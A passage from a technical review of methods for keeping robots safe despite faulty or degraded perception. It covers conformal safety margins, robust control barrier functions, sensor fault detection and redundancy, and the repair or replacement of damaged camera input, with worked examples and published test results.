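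One radius for all states is also wasteful, because a camera may locate a nearby object far better than a distant one. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng and Waite, 2025) divides the possible states into regions and computes a bound for each. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, searches for the division that gives the tightest bounds. The bounds don't account for how well the sensors are currently working, so the margin in an easy region would stay small even if the lens were greasy.

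### Margins in the controller

Engineers can also build the margin into the rule that limits a robot's commands. A control barrier function, *h*, is a formula that is positive inside a safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller may only use commands that satisfy

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

where α is a positive number (the general version allows any suitable increasing function). The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly *h* may fall, and on the edge it may not fall at all. A robot that starts inside the region therefore stays there.

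If a robot rolling towards a wall must stay at least 0.3 m away, *h* is the distance to the wall minus 0.3 m. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 1.3 m away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.8 m away. If the ordinary controller's command would exceed the limit, the software replaces it with the nearest command that meets the condition.

If the camera reports 1.0 m when the true distance is 0.8 m, the condition allows 0.7 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. If the error persists, the robot can end up only 0.1 m from the wall.

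Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a term for the error:

rate of change of *h* − *e* × (A + B × size of the command) ≥ −α × *h*

The software computes both sides from the estimated state. Here *e* is the largest possible error of the estimate, and A and B measure how strongly the condition depends on the state. For the wall, A is 1 and B is 0, so the speed limit becomes *h* − *e*. With *e* = 0.2 m and a reported distance of 1.0 m, the limit is 0.5 m/s, which is exactly the correct value for the true distance.

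The guarantee contains no tolerated error rate like KnowNo's ε. In return, *e* has to be a true upper limit for every measurement the robot could receive in the safe region. Dean and colleagues propose getting it from the density of the training data:

error ≤ *L* × γ + σ ÷ √(number of training examples within distance γ)

*L* reflects how much the answer can change between nearby states, and σ reflects the noise in the training labels. If *L* = 0.5, γ = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, a state with 16 training examples nearby has an error of at most 0.15. With four examples the limit rises to 0.25, and with none the error has no limit. This can guide an engineer to collect more images in states where the condition tolerates little error.

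This count does not reveal sensor faults, however, because it depends on the robot's true state rather than on the image. If someone smears grease on the lens while the robot is in a well-covered position, the number of nearby examples stays the same but the real error grows. The theory also assumes that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state, but a black image could come from any state, and a frozen image comes from a state the robot has already left.

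Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. When they shifted the measured tilt by 0.2 (presumably radians, or about 11 degrees), an ordinary barrier function let the Segway leave its safe region, but the measurement-robust version kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the position and tilt from a virtual camera. The largest error in the run that stayed safe was 0.201, so their assumed limit *e* of 0.2 was slightly too low even in a clean simulation.

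If *e* is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the condition, and a balancing machine can't simply stop. Engineers often let the software break the condition at a penalty, but Dean and colleagues point out that the controller is then no longer guaranteed to enforce safety. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined the method with backup sets, a technique for constructing regions in which a safe command always exists. They tested it on a real Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera.

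*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) describes a version of this method that doesn't require the designer to know the size of the error in advance. That would suit sensor faults, since nobody knows beforehand how far off a dirty camera will be. The method is demonstrated only in simulation.

### A margin for labels

Keeping farther from an object doesn't help when the detector has labelled a metal bowl as plastic, but a planner can allow for labelling errors by considering every label that is plausible given the sensor reading. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) takes this approach with a shield, software that blocks unsafe actions. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible states for each observation, and the shield allows an action only if it is allowed in every one of those states. The case study is an experimental system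 that guides aircraft on taxiways using neural networks for perception.

In the kitchen, a detector that gave the bowl 55% for plastic and 45% for metal would produce a set with both labels. Putting the bowl in the microwave is safe only if it is plastic, so the shield would block that action.

The shield builds its sets of possible labels from the perception module's own confidence and a calibration set, so a fault absent from the calibration set can make them wrong. For example, if glare leaves only "plastic" in the set for a metal bowl, the shield will let the robot put the bowl in the microwave. The guarantee also applies to each observation separately, so the chance of at least one miss grows over an errand.

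## Margins that widen as sensing gets worse

A margin calibrated in clear air is too small in smoke. Suppose a robot's software overestimates the distance to the nearest wall by 10 cm on average, and the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones rare. The chance that an error exceeds a margin *m* is then e^(−*m* ÷ 10 cm). With a margin of 23 cm, the chance is 10%, so the margin covers 90% of errors. If smoke doubles every error, the chance rises to e^(−23 ÷ 20), or about 32%, and the same margin covers only 68%.

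The owner could add smoky cases to the calibration set, but it matters how:

| Calibration | Margin, clear air | Margin, smoke | Coverage, clear air | Coverage, smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air only | 23 cm | 23 cm | 90% | 68% |
| Equal mix, one margin | 35 cm | 35 cm | 97% | 83% |
| Separate margins | 23 cm | 46 cm | 90% | 90% |

A single margin calibrated on a mix of clear-air and smoke data meets the 90% target on average, but it is too wide in clear air and too narrow in smoke. Separate margins for the two conditions fix both problems, but they need calibration data from smoke and a way for the robot to measure how smoky it is.

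### Setting the margin from visibility

*SCORE* (Kim and Kim, 2026) sets a drone's margin from the visibility it measures in flight. It is meant for caves, mines and collapsed buildings, where dust and smoke interfere with the sensors and a wide margin can rule out the only passage.

SCORE counts errors in one direction only:

error = max(0, estimated distance to the nearest obstacle − true distance)

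If the software estimates that a wall is 1.5 m away when it is 1.2 m away, the error is 0.3 m. If the software estimates 1.0 m, the error counts as zero, because underestimating the distance doesn't lead to a crash.

Severity is 2.996 divided by the visibility in metres, so 8 m of visibility gives 0.37 and 4 m gives 0.75. The drone's software estimates severity from the number of pulses that return to the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. It needs no visibility meter or weather labels. Fog scatters the pulses, so fewer return. A curve fitted to past data converts the count into a severity, and the margin can only grow as the count falls.

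The calibration divides each error by the typical error at that severity and takes the cut-off from these ratios. In flight, the software multiplies the cut-off by the typical error at the current severity. In the smoke example, the cut-off is 2.3 and the typical errors are 10 and 20 cm, so the margins are 23 and 46 cm.

Kim and Kim tested this on real recordings from five kinds of weather, with a 90% target:

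| Weather | Cases | Coverage, one margin of 2.40 m | Coverage, margin set by visibility | Average margin set by visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 624 | 90.7% | 90.1% | 2.48 m |
| Snow | 530 | 88.3% | 89.2% | 2.49 m |
| Rain | 308 | 89.6% | 83.1% | 2.35 m |
| Light fog | 354 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 2.67 m |
| Dense fog | 202 | 76.2% | 92.6% | 3.24 m |

Results improved a lot in dense fog, with an extra 0.84 m of margin, but stayed well below target in light fog and got worse in rain. A version calibrated separately for each kind of weather, with correct labels, reached only 83.1% in both light fog and rain, so the visibility estimate isn't the main problem. The test scenes probably differed from the calibration scenes with the same weather label, which would break exchangeability even within one kind of weather.

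Errors also depend on how far away the wall appears to be. In simulated fog with 4 m of visibility, a single margin covered 53% of cases in the worst range of estimated distances. Using a separate margin for each range raised that to 95% and reduced the average margin from 0.32 m to 0.19 m.

The pulse count detects only faults that stop pulses from returning. A frozen lidar would repeat a scan with a normal count, so the margin would stay at its clear-air value. A greasy camera lens wouldn't change the count either. Each sensor needs its own measure of severity and calibration data that covers the severities expected in use.

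### Where a sensor returns nothing

A margin is an amount added to a reading, so it can't help when the sensor returns nothing. If the lidar gets no return from 15% of the space near obstacles, the error there has no upper limit, so the 90th percentile of all errors has no upper limit either. Kim and Kim therefore argue that no finite margin gives coverage where a sensor is blind, and that a drone needs a second sensor with different weaknesses.

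They paired lidar with a thermal camera, because long-wave infrared light gets through fog roughly twice as well as visible light, though less so in dense fog. The software divides space into small cubes, or cells, and applies each sensor's own margin to the cells it returns. A cell counts as bounded if either sensor returns it. These are the shares of cells near obstacles that the software could bound:

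| Conditions | Lidar alone | Thermal alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 21% | 44% | 62% |
| 8 m visibility | 12% | 27% | 37% |
| 4 m visibility | 9% | 15% | 23% |

The two sensors rarely return the same cell, so their combined share is nearly the sum of their separate shares. The second sensor therefore mostly lets the drone judge more places, and it rarely improves a distance the lidar has already measured. Even with both sensors, the software couldn't bound 38% of these cells in clear air, so the drone has to treat them as closed. Kim and Kim simulated both sensors, after fitting the simulation to real recordings from bad weather.

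The shape of the margin also affects how much space it takes up. Many planners enclose an obstacle in a box or in its convex hull, the shape a tight rubber sheet would make around it, and then enlarge that shape. In a bent tunnel, this fills the inside of the bend. SCORE's margin follows the wall at a constant distance. On scans of a real cave, at 90% coverage, SCORE's margin left 37.6 m² of free space, compared with 34.3 m² for the convex hull and 27.9 m² for the box.

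Kim and Kim then simulated 50 flights through the cave with each shape, in fog with 4 to 40 m of visibility. The drone reached the goal without touching a wall 49 times with SCORE's shape, 35 times with the hull and 27 times with the box. These flights compared only the shapes. Kim and Kim tested the margin set by visibility only on recorded data.

### A margin that moves while the robot brakes

If the margin can change during a run, a robot that was safely outside the danger zone can end up inside it, or too close to stop in time. *KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a later paper by the same two researchers, addresses this. Its keepout, the zone that the vehicle's centre must avoid, consists of the mapped walls expanded by the vehicle's radius and the calibrated margin.

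KEPT measures how degraded sensing is separately in each 30-degree wedge of the lidar's view. It divides the share of pulses that returned by the share expected to return, given the walls already on the map. This ratio puts the wedge into one of four classes, each with its own margin, so the margin can be wide towards the smoke and narrow behind the vehicle.

Kim and Kim tested the margins on recordings from a tracked ground robot in indoor smoke. Coverage on held-out parts of the recordings was 90.0%. A single margin for all conditions gave 87.3% coverage in the foggiest quarter and 91.3% in the clearest. The interval for the foggiest quarter was 82.6% to 91.5%, so these data only weakly support using separate margins. They support calibration much more strongly, because a fixed 0.3 m buffer gave only 57% coverage. But the calibrated keepout took up about 77% of the space, compared with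 26% for the fixed buffer.

The braking rule is a barrier function like the ones in the section on perception errors, with a moving edge:

distance to the keepout − 0.04 m − (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × deceleration) ≥ 0

The 0.04 m allows for the vehicle straying from its planned path. The closing speed is only the part of the velocity that points at the keepout. With a deceleration of 2 m/s², a drone flying straight at a wall at 1.5 m/s must be at least 0.60 m from the keepout. A drone flying parallel to the wall needs only 0.04 m at any speed. The software checks the rule when it accepts a plan and for every command, 100 times a second, with a little extra distance because braking takes time to build up.

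Kim and Kim tested KEPT in a simulated tunnel against the usual arrangement, in which the planner treats the keepout as an ordinary obstacle with its own extra buffer. Over 189 paired flights, the drone entered the keepout in 8 flights with KEPT and in 27 with the usual arrangement. It reached the goal 132 times with KEPT and 126 times without, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking only the plans or only the commands reduced entries about as much as checking both.

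The keepout grew during these flights, and in 362 episodes this left the drone's planned position inside its safety margin. A push away from the wall resolved 315 of these, and resetting the software's reference position resolved the rest. The rule can also be too cautious. In clear air, at the larger of two clearance settings, KEPT reached fewer goals (28 against 41 in 48 pairs), partly because some drones started so close to the keepout that the software rejected every plan and they never left their starting positions.

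The flights replayed growing keepouts fitted to earlier calibration flights, so the drone didn't choose its margins live. The true danger zone also lay at least 0.465 m inside the keepout, so entering the keepout didn't mean a crash was close. The result supports the braking rule but doesn't show that the margins would be right in real smoke.

### Coverage of a cell and coverage of a flight

KEPT's 90% is the chance that the keepout includes any single cell that is too close to a wall at a given moment. The chance of missing at least one such cell therefore grows over a flight, and would reach 88% after 20 of them if the errors were independent. Errors in neighbouring cells tend to occur together, which lowers that figure, but the calibration doesn't show by how much.

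Kim and Kim split the risk over a whole flight into two parts:

P(the drone is ever too close to a wall) ≤ P(it ever enters the keepout) + P(the keepout is ever wrong where the drone is)

The braking rule reduces the first part. Limiting the second would require much stricter calibration. One simple way to limit the chance of any miss over 100 positions to 10% is to allow a 0.1% chance at each. With the exponential errors above, the margin would grow from 23 to 69 cm in clear air and from 46 to 138 cm in smoke, and each severity class would need at least 999 calibration cases.

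Even that would assume that errors along the drone's route are like errors elsewhere, although the planner chooses the route from the same faulty map. The worst-position scores in *Perceive With Confidence* avoid that assumption and cover a whole run, but they require a margin of about 0.7 m.

### A margin learned from context

The measure of severity can be learned instead of chosen by hand. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, a small neural network uses 20 features, such as passage width, obstacle density and robot speed, to set the margin at each point on the path. Training penalizes a margin that is too small four times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. A conformal step then adds a fixed offset, calculated from separate calibration data, to bring coverage back to the target.

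The tests used five simulated environments, including offices and a shopping mall, with 1,250 trials per method. They added three kinds of fault, separately and together:

- a lidar that misses glass 18.8% of the time
- hidden areas that conceal 57.5% of the obstacles
- drift in the robot's estimate of its own position, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m

With no margin, the robot succeeded 78% of the time on average, about 10 percentage points less than with a single conformal margin and 14 less than with the learned one. Based on the path lengths listed for each environment, paths were about 11% longer with the single margin than with no margin, and about 4% longer with the learned margin, though the abstract gives 12.2% and 4.5%. With the learned margin, the robot spent more of its path within 20 cm of an obstacle, 2.9% compared with 1.8%, but it kept its distance in doorways and at corners,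 where collisions were more likely.

The learned margin doesn't reliably widen when sensing gets worse. With more than half of the obstacles hidden, it stayed between 0.16 and 0.24 m, while the single margin was never below 0.32 m. The learned margin also tended to shrink in cluttered or partly hidden areas so that the robot could get through. A narrow margin may be the best choice for finishing the job, because a wider one around visible obstacles doesn't protect against hidden ones, but it doesn't make the robot more cautious when its view is poor. The robot's radius is 0.17 m, so the average margin used, 0.20 m, leaves about 3 cm to spare, far less than a typical position error of 0.5 m.

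The features the paper names describe the map and the path, and none measures whether a sensor is working. An engineer could add such a measure, but the network would still need training data that includes each fault and the true distances. The conformal offset keeps average coverage on target only for the mix of faults in the calibration data.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

If nobody has data from the bad conditions, it is still possible to limit the damage. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one event. "The error is within the margin" is one such event, so

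coverage in use ≥ coverage in calibration − total variation distance

The distance between the errors in clear air and smoke is 25%, the difference at a margin of 14 cm, which 25% of errors exceed in clear air and 50% in smoke. The 23 cm margin therefore covers at least 90 − 25 = 65% of errors in smoke, close to the actual 68%. The earlier result for a new fault in 5% of runs is a special case where the distance is at most 5%.

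The bound is a poor guide to choosing a margin because it measures how much probability has moved, not how far. If every error grew from exactly 10.0 cm to exactly 10.1 cm, the distance would be 100% and the bound would guarantee nothing, even though one extra millimetre of margin would be enough. In the smoke example, a 90% guarantee would require calibrating for 115% coverage, which is impossible. Doubling the margin would work, but that can't be worked out from the bound.

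### Cut-offs that allow for a limited shift

Robust conformal prediction picks a cut-off that works for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. The distance usually comes from a family called *f*-divergences. One member is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If a margin has coverage *c* in calibration and the divergence is at most ρ, coverage *z* in use must satisfy

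*z* × ln(*z* ÷ *c*) + (1 − *z*) × ln((1 − *z*) ÷ (1 − *c*)) ≤ ρ

The divergence of the smoke errors from the clear-air errors is about 0.31. With *c* at 90%, *z* could be as low as 60%. Keeping *z* at 90% or more requires a *c* of about 99.8%, which takes a margin of 63 cm. The robot would keep that margin even in clear air, where 23 cm is enough, and smoke requires only 46 cm. The method is more cautious than measuring the severity because it protects against every shift of that size, including some much more harmful than smoke.

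Someone also has to choose ρ in advance. Knowing that 0.31 is the right value for smoke requires data recorded in smoke, and an owner who has that data could calibrate on it directly.

Robust cut-offs also need a lot of calibration data. For a planner that asks for help, like KnowNo, the same ρ would require about 550 calibration cases. With KnowNo's 400, the robot would have to keep every option and ask for help every time. In the HERACLEs paper, Wang and colleagues mention robust conformal prediction as a way to cover missions drawn from a distribution close to the calibration one, but they leave it out of scope.

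A related method covers deliberate attacks. If an attacker can change the confidence in any option by at most 0.10, the robot can subtract 0.10 from its cut-off. In the bowl example, the cut-off falls from 0.21 to 0.11, and the robot keeps the same two options and asks. If the attacker can change confidence by up to 0.15, the cut-off falls to 0.06, and the robot also keeps the option of putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin.

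Proving the limit is the hard part because a small change to an image can flip a detector's label from metal to plastic, which changes the planner's text completely. Running the network on many copies of the image with random noise added and averaging the results can give a provable limit, but it takes many times as much computation. The limit also covers only small changes to the image, so it doesn't cover a black picture or a replayed video, which changes almost every pixel.

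### Adjusting the margin after each miss

Online conformal prediction needs no calibration data from smoke and no assumption about how conditions change. The robot starts with some margin and updates it after every reading:

- after a miss, when the true error exceeded the margin, it adds η × (1 − ε)
- after a hit, it subtracts η × ε

Here ε is the tolerated error rate and η sets the step size. With ε = 10% and η = 5 cm, a miss adds 4.5 cm to the margin and a hit subtracts 0.5 cm. One miss and nine hits cancel out, so the margin settles where one reading in ten is a miss.

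If no error can exceed *B*, the miss rate over *T* readings differs from the target ε by at most (*B* + η) ÷ (η × *T*), where η is the step size. With *B* at 2 m and η at 5 cm, this bound is about 4 percentage points after 1,000 readings but 41 points after 100, which is too loose to be useful. Larger steps tighten the bound but make the margin fluctuate more.

When smoke arrives in the example, the margin starts at 23 cm and the robot misses 32% of the time. The miss rate takes roughly 55 readings to fall to 12%. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the misses could all come when the smoke arrives, which is when the robot most needs the margin.

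The robot also has to learn the true distance after each reading. Kim and Kim rejected this approach for SCORE because a drone making a single pass through a cave never gets that information. The approach is more practical when the robot can soon check its estimate, for example when it predicts where a person will be in one second and then looks.

### When the same sensor reports the misses

The update rule assumes that the robot is told correctly whether each reading was a hit or a miss. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) shows that when some of these reports are wrong, the error in the miss rate is at most the usual term, which shrinks over time, plus two terms for the wrong reports. One depends on the difference between the number of hits reported as misses and the number of misses reported as hits. The other depends on how far the wrong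 reports can push the margin out of its normal range.

If reports flip at random, the margin becomes too wide. Hits are nine times as common as misses, so most flipped reports record hits as misses. If 5% of reports flip, the true miss rate settles at about 5.6% instead of 10%. At 10% or more, the rule would keep widening the margin until there were no misses. Tests by Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. On a standard image-labelling task with 100 classes, ordinary online conformal prediction ended up with prediction sets that contained nearly all the classes.

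The margin can become too narrow if a robot checks its readings with the same faulty sensor. If a miscalibrated camera puts a wall 30 cm too far away, a second look gives the same distance, and the software records a hit. If the software records a share *s* of the misses as hits and records every real hit correctly, the margin settles at a true miss rate of 10% ÷ (1 − *s*), which is 20% when half of the misses are recorded as hits. If all of them are, the margin shrinks by 0.5 cm at every reading, and the 23 cm are gone after 46 readings. These results follow from the update rule, but Wang and colleagues tested only image tasks and didn't test this one-sided fault.

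They propose two repairs. Their filter ignores reports that can't be true. A reading must be a hit if the margin is larger than the largest possible error, and a miss if the margin is below zero. This keeps the margin from growing or shrinking without limit, but a faulty camera could still shrink it to zero.

The other repair adds test rounds in which the correct report is known. In these rounds, the software uses either a prediction set that contains everything, which is certain to be a hit, or an empty one, which is certain to be a miss, and checks whether the report is correct. It uses the results to estimate how often reports are wrong and corrects later updates. On the image-labelling task, with 50 test rounds out of 10,000, this repair brought coverage back to about 90% and kept the sets small.

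That correction assumes that hits and misses are equally likely to flip. If a sensor hides every miss, the test rounds would show about 10% of reports to be wrong, because about a tenth of those rounds use an empty set. The software would then correct for false misses that never occurred, and would shrink the margin by about 1.2 cm after each reported hit, compared with 0.5 cm without the correction. A robot with this fault needs its reports from something that doesn't share it, such as a bumper, a second type of sensor or a person in the room.

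## Detecting, discarding and repairing bad sensor input

A wider margin allows for a bad reading that has already reached the planner. The robot's software can act earlier by detecting the fault, discarding the damaged part of the reading, or reconstructing what the sensor should have shown. Engineers can also train the robot's network to work with damaged input.

### Simple checks

A few lines of code are enough to catch some faults:

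- Age: each image carries a timestamp, so the software can reject any image older than, say, a fifth of a second.
- Repeats: random noise makes two pictures from a working camera differ slightly even when nothing moves, so an exact repeat almost certainly means a freeze.
- Brightness: an average brightness near zero suggests a blackout.
- Motion: if the arm has moved 10 cm according to its joint readings and the wrist camera's picture hasn't changed, the picture is out of date.

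*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) gives two more examples. A lidar that returns many points at exactly the same place is clearly faulty, and software that receives acceleration readings from three motion sensors can identify one whose reading differs from the other two.

Each check has gaps. Some camera software timestamps an image when it arrives, so a frozen frame can have a recent timestamp. Compression can change a few pixels of a repeated frame, and a picture may be dark because the gripper is inside a cupboard. A greasy lens passes all four checks because its images are recent and bright and change as the arm moves.

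False alarms limit how sensitive a check can be. A check that runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a thousand images would interrupt the robot every 100 seconds on average.

Comparing pictures with the robot's motion is the most promising way to detect a frozen camera, since a frozen picture looks normal on its own. Suh and colleagues mention a 2026 system called ActFovea that checks whether the pictures, joint readings and commands are consistent, and makes the robot fail safely when old video is being replayed.

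### Finding the part that failed

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) separates fault detection, or finding that something is wrong, from fault identification, or finding what is wrong. A robot needs identification to know which sensor it can still use.

Suppose a car's lidar software lists a pedestrian 20 m ahead and its camera software lists nobody. One of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't reveal which. If the car also has radar that agrees with the lidar, a single fault in the camera software explains the disagreement. Any other explanation needs at least two faults.

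Antonante and colleagues developed algorithms that automate this reasoning. Some search for the smallest set of faults that explains all the test results, while others estimate how likely each fault is or train a neural network on the results. All of them use only the outputs of the perception modules, so they work with any detector. In a driving simulator running Baidu's Apollo software, the algorithms typically ran in less than five milliseconds and detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident in realistic scenarios.

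The explanation that assumes the fewest faulty sensors can be wrong. If a knock has turned a bracket that holds both the lidar and the radar, the two sensors will give the same wrong position, and the software will flag the camera as faulty instead.

### What redundancy can and can't do

When an odd number of sensors measure the same thing, the software can take the median, the middle reading. If three sensors measure the distance to a wall and return 1.18 m, 1.20 m and a faulty 9.00 m, the median is 1.20 m, while the average is 3.79 m.

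The median of 2*k* + 1 readings tolerates up to *k* bad ones. The median and the readings above it total *k* + 1, so at least one of them is good, and that good reading is at least as high as the median. By the same reasoning, at least one good reading is as low as the median or lower. The median therefore lies within the range of the good readings, no matter how wrong the bad ones are.

Suppose each sensor fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that most sensors are bad at once, first with only these faults and then with an added 1% chance of a condition, such as thick smoke, that makes them all bad.

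| Sensors | Bad sensors tolerated | Independent faults only | With a 1% shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Adding more sensors never brings the last column below 1%. Sensors of different kinds help more than copies of one sensor, because they share fewer faults.

Most robot arms can't take a median of their cameras' images because the cameras have different views. Software can compare a wrist camera with a scene camera only on something both measure, such as a bowl's position. Sensors that rarely cover the same spot, like the lidar and thermal camera in SCORE, can seldom check each other.

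### Dropping the damaged part of an image

For damage that no simple rule describes, engineers can train an anomaly detector on normal images. One common kind compresses and reconstructs each image, then treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unusual. RENet, a controller for walking robots, does this and falls back on the robot's sense of its own body when the reconstruction error is large. Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, object that this approach discards the whole image when only part of it is bad.

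REDACT applies the median within a single image. It controls a four-legged robot that uses a depth camera to cross hurdles, gaps and steps, and it processes each image as follows:

1. A neural network divides the image into 24 regions, in four rows of six, and describes each one with a list of numbers.
2. From each region's numbers alone, a small extra layer predicts a summary of the whole image.
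3. The software measures how far each prediction lies from the median of the other 23.
4. It drops the regions that lie too far away and passes a combined description of the rest to the controller.

Since 23 is 2 × 11 + 1, the comparison holds up with as many as 11 bad regions.

Kirdwichai and colleagues set the thresholds using only clean simulated runs. They took one image from each of about 3,500 runs and set each region's threshold at the 99th percentile of its distances, much as KnowNo sets its cut-off. They call the calibration approximate, partly because dropping regions changes what the robot does and therefore what it sees. At ten images a second, the robot drops two or three regions a second even with a clean camera. Losing one region from an image does little harm when 23 others remain, but a robot couldn't call a person that often.

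They tested the robot in simulation with four kinds of image damage that were not in its training data, each at the highest strength. The "standard network" is the shallower kind common in walking robots. The last column gives the AUROC for the number of dropped regions, which is the chance that a damaged image has more dropped regions than a clean one.

| Damage | Success, standard network (%) | Success, REDACT without dropping (%) | Success, REDACT (%) | AUROC |
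|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 96.3 | 96.0 | – |
| A tenth of pixels wrong | 9.3 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 0.73 |
| Noise in every pixel | 37.3 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 0.51 |
| Patches missing | 4.4 | 40.0 | 47.6 | 0.94 |
| Vine hanging in front of the camera | 38.1 | 39.0 | 65.7 | 0.95 |

Most of the improvement over the standard network comes from REDACT's better image network and its training. Dropping regions made a large difference only for the vine, which covers part of the image and leaves the rest intact.

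Noise in every pixel disturbs all the regions and their median together, so counting the dropped regions detected it no better than chance. The robot coped with the noise anyway. Kirdwichai and colleagues note more generally that damage that shifts the predictions together may cause little disagreement and go undetected. A frozen image would probably be the extreme case, because all 24 regions come from the same old picture and agree with each other.

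If more than 18 regions of an image exceed their thresholds, the software drops only the six worst and uses the other 18. This rule is questionable because when 18 regions are suspect, the software uses only the six good ones, but when 19 are suspect, it uses 18 regions, including 13 suspect ones. A robot that could stop or ask for help would do better to treat an image this damaged as missing.

On a real Unitree Go2, REDACT cleared hurdles with unfamiliar cardboard pillars beside them in all five trials, while two other controllers failed all five. It also crossed forest logs in 14 of 20 trials, where slippery bark and roots caused some of the trouble. The researchers didn't test the other controllers on the logs because of the risk, so that result has no baseline.

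### Cleaning the image

*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) describes a second network, the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), placed between the camera and the VLA. The CRT takes in every image, damaged or not, and passes a cleaned version to the VLA, which needs no retraining.

The network was trained on 48,660 pairs of images, each made up of a clean frame from a successful simulated run and an artificially damaged copy. The training rewards the network for matching the clean frame pixel by pixel and in structure. It also gives a small reward for output that a second network can't distinguish from a real image, which keeps the result from looking blurry.

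These are success rates (%) for π0.5 on LIBERO and for SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA, on Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks:

| Damage | π0.5 | π0.5 with CRT | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 89 | 58 | 47 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 89 | 33 | 41 |
| Random noise | 87 | 79 | 28 | 35 |
| Black lines over half the image | 2 | 87 | 21 | 32 |
| Black lines over a fifth | 62 | 89 | 20 | 41 |
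| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 40 | 43 |

The recovery from black lines is remarkable, but π0.5 did worse with CRT on noisy images, even though Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues list that result among the recoveries. On LIBERO, SmolVLA also did worse with CRT than without it on clean images (33% against 43%), images with the black square and noisy images.

Whether cleaning every image with CRT improves overall performance depends on how often images are damaged. If the five kinds of damage are equally common, π0.5 gains overall once about 3% of runs have damaged images. SmolVLA loses 11 points on clean images and gains about 10 on damaged ones, so it gains overall only if more than half of its runs have damaged images. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching CRT on only after detecting damage, but leave this to future work.

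The tests used the same five kinds of damage and the same tasks as the training, so they give little evidence of how CRT would handle a cracked lens or an unfamiliar kitchen. CRT also works on one image at a time, so it would not correct a frozen camera feed, in which each image looks clean.

### Predicting a missing view

Cleaning images cannot help when a camera stops sending them. *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this case, MAIL-Bench, with 18 simulated kitchen jobs in 50 scenes each. A VLA first tries each scene with every camera working. If it succeeds, the simulator replays the scene and cuts off the wrist camera, the cameras on the robot's base, or all of them, at 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the VLA took on its first try. The score for each fault is the share of these replayed scenes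 that the VLA still solves.

Their remedy, MINT, has three parts:

- Training: the VLA gets further training in which 40% of the episodes lack some or all camera views. A flag marks each missing camera, and the network ignores that camera's input completely.
- Prediction: for a lost wrist camera, the software estimates how the picture was moving between the last two images and continues that movement. For lost base cameras, it uses a world model, a network that predicts future images from the robot's commands.
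- Withdrawal: the world model also predicts the wrist camera's view, which the software can compare with the real one. If the two differ too much, if another check fails, or after 64 steps (3.2 seconds), the software withdraws the prediction for the rest of the job and marks the camera as missing.

Jiang and colleagues tested several versions of GR00T to separate the effects of the parts. The fault columns give the percentage of solved scenes that the VLA still solved when the fault began at 30% of the job. The overall score averages the first column with all nine fault conditions.

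| Version of GR00T | Success, all cameras | Wrist lost | Base cameras lost | All lost | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0 | 16.5 | 24.7 | 4.8 | 24.6 |
| More ordinary training, with prediction | 53.2 | 29.4 | 31.6 | 7.9 | 35.1 |
| Missing-view training, no prediction | 54.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 43.8 |
| MINT (missing-view training and prediction) | 54.4 | 45.7 | 50.4 | 14.7 | 46.2 |

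Most of MINT's improvement comes from the missing-view training. Prediction adds 2.4 points to the overall score (95% interval 0.8 to 4.4) and needs an extra 9.2 GiB of graphics memory. It adds about ten points when the base cameras fail early and nothing when they fail 60% of the way through the job. The comparison with the original GR00T overstates MINT's benefit, because additional ordinary training already raised success with all cameras from 45% to 53%.

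MINT also raised π0.5's overall score from 25.7 to 34.9, but there was no π0.5 with ordinary extra training to compare it with. When the wrist camera was lost early, π0.5 did no better with MINT than without it. On a real AgiBot G2, a wheeled robot with two arms, MINT beat the original GR00T under every kind of camera loss, with ten trials for each task and condition.

The software doesn't check the extrapolated wrist picture during the first 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds. In the tests by Suh and colleagues, a frozen wrist picture had already sent the arm badly off course by that time. An extrapolated picture should stay accurate for longer than a frozen one, but 3.2 seconds is a long time to go without a check when the arm is close to a glass.

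MAIL-Bench also flags a lost camera as soon as it fails. A frozen camera keeps sending images, so MINT would treat it as working until another check detected the freeze.

### Training for the same movement

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains the VLA to make the same movement whether its input is clean or disturbed, without repairing the images. At each training step, the software picks one kind of disturbance, favouring those that currently raise the VLA's error most and those it has rarely tried. It also adds small worst-case changes to the images and to the demonstrated movements.

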